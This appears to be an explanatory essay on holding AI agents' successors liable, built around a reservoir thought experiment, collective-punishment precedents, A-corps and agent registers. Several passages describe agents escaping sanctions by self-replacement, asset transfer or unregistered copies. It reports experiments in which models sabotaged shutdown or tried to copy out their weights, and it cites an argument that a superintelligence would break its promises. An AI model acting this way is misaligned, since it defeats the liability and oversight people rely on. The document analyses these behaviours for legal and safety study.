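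Human rights organisations have repeatedly challenged the demolitions in Israel's Supreme Court as a war crime that punishes innocent people for what others did. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying state from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials say this exception covers the demolitions, and Benmelech and colleagues report that the court had repeatedly declined to interfere. If deterring future attackers counts as a military necessity, the exception could cover almost any penalty on relatives that deters attacks. The moral objection to using innocent people as a means applies even if the demolitions save lives.

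### Why penalties on groups can work

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson offers a different explanation of how such penalties deter in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). A government may punish a group because its members are well placed to find and control the wrongdoer, even if it doesn't think they are all to blame. The threat of a shared penalty gives them a reason to watch each other and to restrain or expel someone who is about to do wrong.

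*Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023), an economic study of collective punishment, describes several examples. The judge and economist Richard Posner argued that early societies made relatives pay for each other's wrongs because people had so little privacy that a family usually knew who was guilty. Bangladesh's Grameen Bank lent to small groups of villagers who guaranteed each other's loans. The villagers chose their own partners and could tell who would repay, which the bank could not.

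Blackstone made a similar point when he wrote that relatives would try to stop a traitor. Intervention by relatives may also explain part of what happened in the West Bank and Gaza, because Israeli officials say some families contacted the army to stop a relative's attack and save their home. Any attacks prevented this way are evidence that relatives can intervene, but they don't show that the attacker was thinking of them.

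The successor at the reservoir did not exist in January, so it could not have watched the creator, refused to work with it or warned the neighbour. The creator is certain not to be among those who pay, so liability can deter it only through its concern for the successor or the successor's aims, which is the weight on the successor in the earlier calculations. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* helps to show how much it matters that the creator does not pay. Suppose someone in a crowd of 200 protesters breaks a window worth $500. Fining all 200 people $500 each costs the culprit as much as catching him and fining him alone would, because he is certain to be among those who pay.

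Levinson's account could apply if the two agents overlapped. Suppose the creator switches on the successor two weeks before shutting down, and the successor will owe the 300 unless it reports the cheating during that time. The successor then has a reason to look at the meter, and the neighbour may catch the creator while the creator still has the money. A creator that foresaw this would shut down before the successor started, or hide the readings.

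*Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* argues that the Athenians saw collective penalties mainly as a deterrent, but that group members monitoring each other explains only a small subset of them. Some of the others may have relied on concern for the people who would suffer, though their use does not show that they worked.

### What carries over to successors

The human evidence makes it plausible that concern for others can deter even someone who expects to be dead, but it gives no reason to think that a creator will care about what it builds. People don't choose their parents, and most care about them whatever the law threatens, whereas a creator can choose to build an agent whose future it doesn't care about.

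Resentment could carry over more easily. A cooperative successor that pays 300 for January may conclude that keeping the agreement does not protect it. In the earlier example of a hundred creators, the threat deterred 40, which saved 4,000 units of water, and 30 successors paid. If resentment led seven of those 30 to overdraw by 50 units a month each for a year before anyone stopped them, they would take 4,200 extra units, more than the threat had saved. Some successors might be incapable of resentment, but the neighbour could not count on that.

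Mistakes also weaken the threat, as the faulty meters did earlier, and frequent mistakes can remove it. The precautionary demolitions hit families whether or not anyone in the house had done wrong, so staying out of the conflict did not protect them. Suppose an agent at the reservoir plans to replace itself in March anyway, for ordinary reasons, and cares about its successor as much as itself. If it cheats, it gains 100 and its successor expects to lose 150. But if the neighbour wrongly charges the successors of honest agents one time in six, an honest agent's successor expects to lose 50. Cheating then adds only 100 to the successor's expected loss, which equals the agent's gain, so the threat gives the agent no reason to stay honest.

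The neighbour may have little reason to avoid such mistakes. In the protesters example, the fines raise $100,000 for a $500 window, and innocent people pay $99,500 of it. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* does not recommend such fines, and warns that an enforcer who ignores the harm to innocent people will see no reason to pay for an investigation.

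## How the question arises for AI agents that can copy or replace themselves

An AI agent's successors can be harder to find than a traitor's relatives. Whoever enforces a rule may not know which program broke it, how many programs took part, or which of the programs now running came from the culprit. Many writers on AI have therefore come to the question of successors by first asking how to tell one AI agent from another.

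### Which agent to sanction

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification for AI. "Thin" identification ties each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to know whose money they are moving. "Thick" identification sorts AI programs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can sanction the unit that did wrong. If a shop employee goes on a murderous rampage, holding the shop liable may help, but nobody would want a legal system that could not also sanction the employee, because the shop can't watch all its staff all the time. Similarly, someone who checked every decision an AI agent made would lose most of the benefit of having one.

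The argument for thick identification uses twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, the problem is worse, because Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and transfer her own property to Betty so that nobody can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case but as one in the second, punishing both whenever either does wrong.

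The example fits the reservoir fairly well, although the twins live at the same time. A creator that cares nothing for its successor is like Betty in the first case, with a weight of 0. A creator that only wants its valley watered is closer to the second case, since it doesn't mind which agent runs the pumps. If sharing goals makes two agents one, this creator and its successor might count as a single agent even if the successor is honest. Diamantis would instead look for the fault that caused the wrong, and the European courts would look for the continuing business. The example only shows where a sanction would change behaviour. Arbel and colleagues set aside whether AI agents matter morally, so their test could show that charging an honest successor would deter its creator without showing that the charge was fair.

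The test is also hard to apply because identical code doesn't guarantee shared goals. One copy of a model may have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, and another to Copenhagen. An agent's goal may also be to help its user itself, not just for the user to get help. A creator with that goal gains nothing when its successor succeeds, so it could give even an exact copy of itself a weight of 0.

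### Tying liability to a pool of assets

Arbel and colleagues propose a solution that doesn't require anyone to work out an AI's goals. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a legal entity that humans own and AI programs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and the law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it was signed with that key or under a permission issued with it. The AI in charge could give other programs narrow permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public register would show who owned the A-corp, and a bank could use it to check a program's permissions in a fraction of a second, much as web browsers check websites' identities.

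Property is supposed to group programs with compatible goals. Every AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, whatever its goals. An AI that manages an A-corp therefore has reason to share control only with programs whose goals fit its own, since others might waste the A-corp's money or get it fined. Managers will make mistakes, and A-corps whose managers make too many will go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, so that fines can deter them.

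Suppose only A-corps may draw from the reservoir, and the one that overdrew owns pumps worth 500. Replacing its AI in March would then make no legal difference. The A-corp took the water in January and still exists in April, so it owes the 300, and nobody has to decide whether the AI now running it is the one that cheated.

This seems to satisfy the identity principle because the wrongdoer pays, but an honest AI that took over in March to water the valley would still have 300 less for that work. If that AI has interests of its own, the objection to punishing it remains. Otherwise, the loss falls only on the human owners, who chose to own an A-corp and could have supervised it.

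The A-corp also doesn't give the creator a reason to care about the future. An AI that wanted only to spend the 100 in February loses nothing when its A-corp pays in April. The A-corp's owners do lose money, so they have the same reason as an employer to pay for weekly readings or choose a more reliable AI.

### Leaving one A-corp for another

An AI could try to abandon an A-corp the way a trucker abandons a company. Suppose its owner registers a second A-corp, and in March the AI transfers the pumps to it for nothing, leaving assets worth 20 in the first. A neighbour that wins a judgment for 300 can then collect only 20. The expected penalty falls to 10, while the gain is 100.

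Arbel and colleagues count identity switching by criminals among the important objections to their scheme. They don't expect AIs to set up a separate A-corp for every program, because each one costs money to register and fund, and having so many would hinder business. They point out that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a good reason to expect few A-corps, but an agent needs only one new A-corp to escape liability. If it gains 100 by cheating and the new A-corp costs 50, it still profits by 50.

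Existing law offers better protection. A court could undo the transfer of the pumps, and the register would show that the same human owned both A-corps. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could make them pay more if they had left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it to hide a fraud. The law could also require every A-corp to keep 180 in a locked reserve, which would work like a bond. If the AI leaves everything behind, including the pumps, the neighbour can collect, so changing A-corps is an escape only if the AI takes something valuable with it.

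An AI might instead copy itself to a server outside any A-corp. Arbel and colleagues call such a copy "unbanked". It would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would rather deal with an A-corp whose contracts they could enforce. But some sellers prefer anonymity and others prefer not to ask who is buying, so Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually make registration compulsory and penalise businesses that fail to check for it. The scheme would then depend heavily on policing sellers of computing power.

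### Agents that nobody owns

Every A-corp has a human owner, but Leibo and colleagues expect that many AI agents will have no identifiable owner. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could outlive its owner, or the owner could hide behind anonymous companies. An identifiable owner may still argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Not all such agents would be criminal. People might trust an AI to settle disputes and keep using it after its owner died, until the AI or its surroundings changed and its decisions began to do harm.

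In these cases they would make the AI itself open to sanctions. It would need an "address", meaning a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. For a human this is a body and a name, for a company it is a registered office, and for an AI it might be an entry in a register or a cryptographic key.

An address is useful only while it stays connected to the agent behind it, and that connection breaks when a new program takes over an old key or an old program gets a new one. Such switches are rare among humans because changing identity takes effort, sometimes called identity friction. Even the directors of Australia's phoenix companies had to form a new company each time they left debts behind. Software faces very little of this friction. Arbel and colleagues say that starting another copy of an AI model is millions of times easier than stealing a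 human identity or creating a corporate one.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the comparison with arrested ships. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), an American court decided who was entitled to the casks, in a way that bound even people it could not find. It did not hold the casks responsible, although the case was named after them. If ships are similar, arresting one puts pressure on the people who would lose it. Seizing the funds of an ownerless AI could compensate a victim, but it would deter only if the AI itself responded to the prospect of losing the money.

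They also distinguish persons that the law creates, such as companies, from persons that it merely recognises, such as humans. This distinction would probably affect whether successors are liable. If an AI agent were a legal person like a company, a court could follow *Carrefour* and hold whoever continued its business liable. If it were more like a human, the rule that nobody answers for another's crime would apply in full.

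Ancient Rome had another way to deal with agents that could not own property. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*, and people who dealt with the slave could generally claim against the master only up to the fund's value. They could still claim for a year after the slave died or the master sold or freed him. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a "digital peculium" for AI agents, a fund to pay for harm they cause. If the fund were tied to the reservoir pumps rather than to a particular program, changing the program in March would not affect the neighbour's claim. But unlike a bond, a fund that an agent trades with may be empty by the time anyone reads the meters.

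### Records that pass down a line of agents

Sanctions on one agent or one fund may miss a creator that can keep replacing itself. As Leibo and colleagues suggest, a community could instead let a new agent inherit its creator's reputation. This approach would work partly through how the community treats newcomers.

Suppose an agent on trial loses 20 a month because its neighbours insist on daily meter readings and payment in advance. If every new agent has to serve a trial, five months is enough to deter a creator that cares fully about its successor, because the successor would lose 100 and the escape brings in only 90. However, every honest newcomer would also lose 100.

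If the neighbours can see which agent made which, they can limit trials to the successors of known cheats. Because the meters expose half of all cheats, each trial then has to last more than nine months to have the same effect, or more than 18 months for a creator with a weight of 0.5. If a successor could show within three months that it was reliable, precaution would not justify trials that long.

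A public record of descent would also help honest agents. An agent that replaced itself to fix a fault could pass on its reputation, and its successor could skip the trial. Honest creators would then want to register their successors, which would make an agent without a recorded creator look suspicious. But a good reputation would be worth buying, so a cheat might pay an honest agent for its key. A line of agents could also use up its reputation in one profitable fraud.

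In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulated human brains, or "ems", that can copy themselves. The copies of one human form a clan, and some copies, called spurs, exist for only a few hours to do a single task. The threat of punishment next week would do little to deter a spur that will end tonight, unless its clan would be punished and it cares about the clan. Sanctions on a group's goals, which Bostrom and Shulman suggested, might therefore deter such a spur. A clan that would be penalized could also stop copying members who cheated, whereas the successor at the reservoir came too late to prevent anything.

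### Registering agents that other agents make

A complete record of descent must include agents made by other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties each AI system to one or more identified people or organisations. Each system would also carry digital legal terms, and software would check its actions against them while the system runs. The paper's definition of an AI agent expressly includes agents created by other agents, copies an agent makes of itself, and several agents acting together. An agent therefore could not put its successor outside the rules just by building it without human help.

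Existing technical systems can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but according to Blycha and colleagues, they cannot establish who is legally responsible for it. If the creator and the successor were registered to the same company, the neighbour could bill that company without deciding whether the two were the same agent. But nobody can use a register to trace an agent that was never entered in it. Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered agents able to replicate themselves could contribute to broad economic instability.

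When people and companies are liable for the harm an AI agent causes, there is often no need to hold the agent's successor liable. Krook would hold users liable for knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards, and developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. Blycha and colleagues report that in November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleged that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. A developer usually outlasts the agents it runs, so it can't escape such a claim by replacing them. This approach doesn't address harm that no human could reasonably have prevented, which is the main reason Arbel and colleagues give for sanctioning AI agents directly.

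These schemes remain proposals, although some of their parts already work. The technology for checking digital keys is widely used, and Wyoming and Tennessee legally recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software. But Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the infrastructure for A-corps doesn't exist yet, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question.

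### Whether an AI would respond to the threat

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual ways of keeping an agent in line, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. An agent that could cheat, build a successor and delete itself within a second would be an extreme example.

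Like agents that value their own continuation, agents that value resources or freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, since they could enjoy neither once switched off. Arbel and colleagues accept that writers on AI generally see the tendency of goal-seeking agents to acquire resources as a risk, but they hope to use it as leverage. An AI that cared mainly about its A-corp might let another program replace it, because the A-corp would carry on, but it would still have a reason to resist anyone who tried to close the A-corp.

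Evidence is limited on whether present AI systems care what happens to later ones. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments that Palisade Research published in July 2025, in which AI models had a chance to stop a computer from shutting them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies.

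That inference is fairly weak. A model might react to an alarming sentence in its instructions without valuing its copies. An exact copy is also the easiest kind of successor to care about, but the creator at the reservoir builds an agent with a different character.

A 2024 Anthropic experiment, which Arbel and colleagues also cite, is more relevant to the question. A model tried to copy out its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to protect its goals from future training. If that was its real reason, it gave some weight to what later versions of itself would pursue, and a sanction that set back those goals might influence it. But a model that resists changes to its goals may also be reluctant to escape punishment by building a successor that rejects its dishonesty.

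Neither experiment measured how much an AI would give up to spare its successor a penalty. Researchers could test this by giving AI agents a chance to cheat for profit in a simulated market just before another agent replaced them. They could tell some agents that the replacement would pay any fine and tell the others that nobody would. If the first group cheated less, that would be some evidence of concern for successors. Repeating the test with replacements that had other goals would show what kind of successor mattered to the agents. Arbel and colleagues' online simulation lets readers watch language models respond to changing legal incentives. It may persuade sceptics that penalties can influence an AI's choices, but an AI that responds to its own penalty may still ignore its successor's.

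### An AI too powerful to punish

Liability only works if someone can enforce it. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, in return for a promised share of the universe's resources. Humans could not punish the superintelligence for breaking its promise, and the essay argues that the AI would probably have no other reason to keep it.

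The essay also suggests thinking of the weaker AI as a different person from its smarter version. Even a sincere promise by the first might not bind the second, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four. In the reservoir case, the creator might sincerely agree to the limit of 100 units and then grow strong enough to seize the whole reservoir. The neighbour could announce that successors were liable, but it couldn't enforce that liability.

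The argument concerns systems nobody has built, and it depends on a very large difference in power. According to the essay, weaker AIs may still keep their deals. Others can make an AI bear a loss as long as it has to buy its computing power from them, because they can refuse to sell.

The essay describes one way to make agreements hold without later punishment. Researchers at MIRI studied programs that could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

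A neighbour with a similar ability could read the creator's code in January and refuse to share the reservoir unless it could prove that the creator would keep to the limit and build only successors that did the same. A creator that wanted water would then have to be honest from the start, so there would be no penalty for a successor to inherit. But according to the essay, humans cannot read an AI's mind well enough to tell what it will become, so for now they could not make such an agreement with a creator that planned to change.
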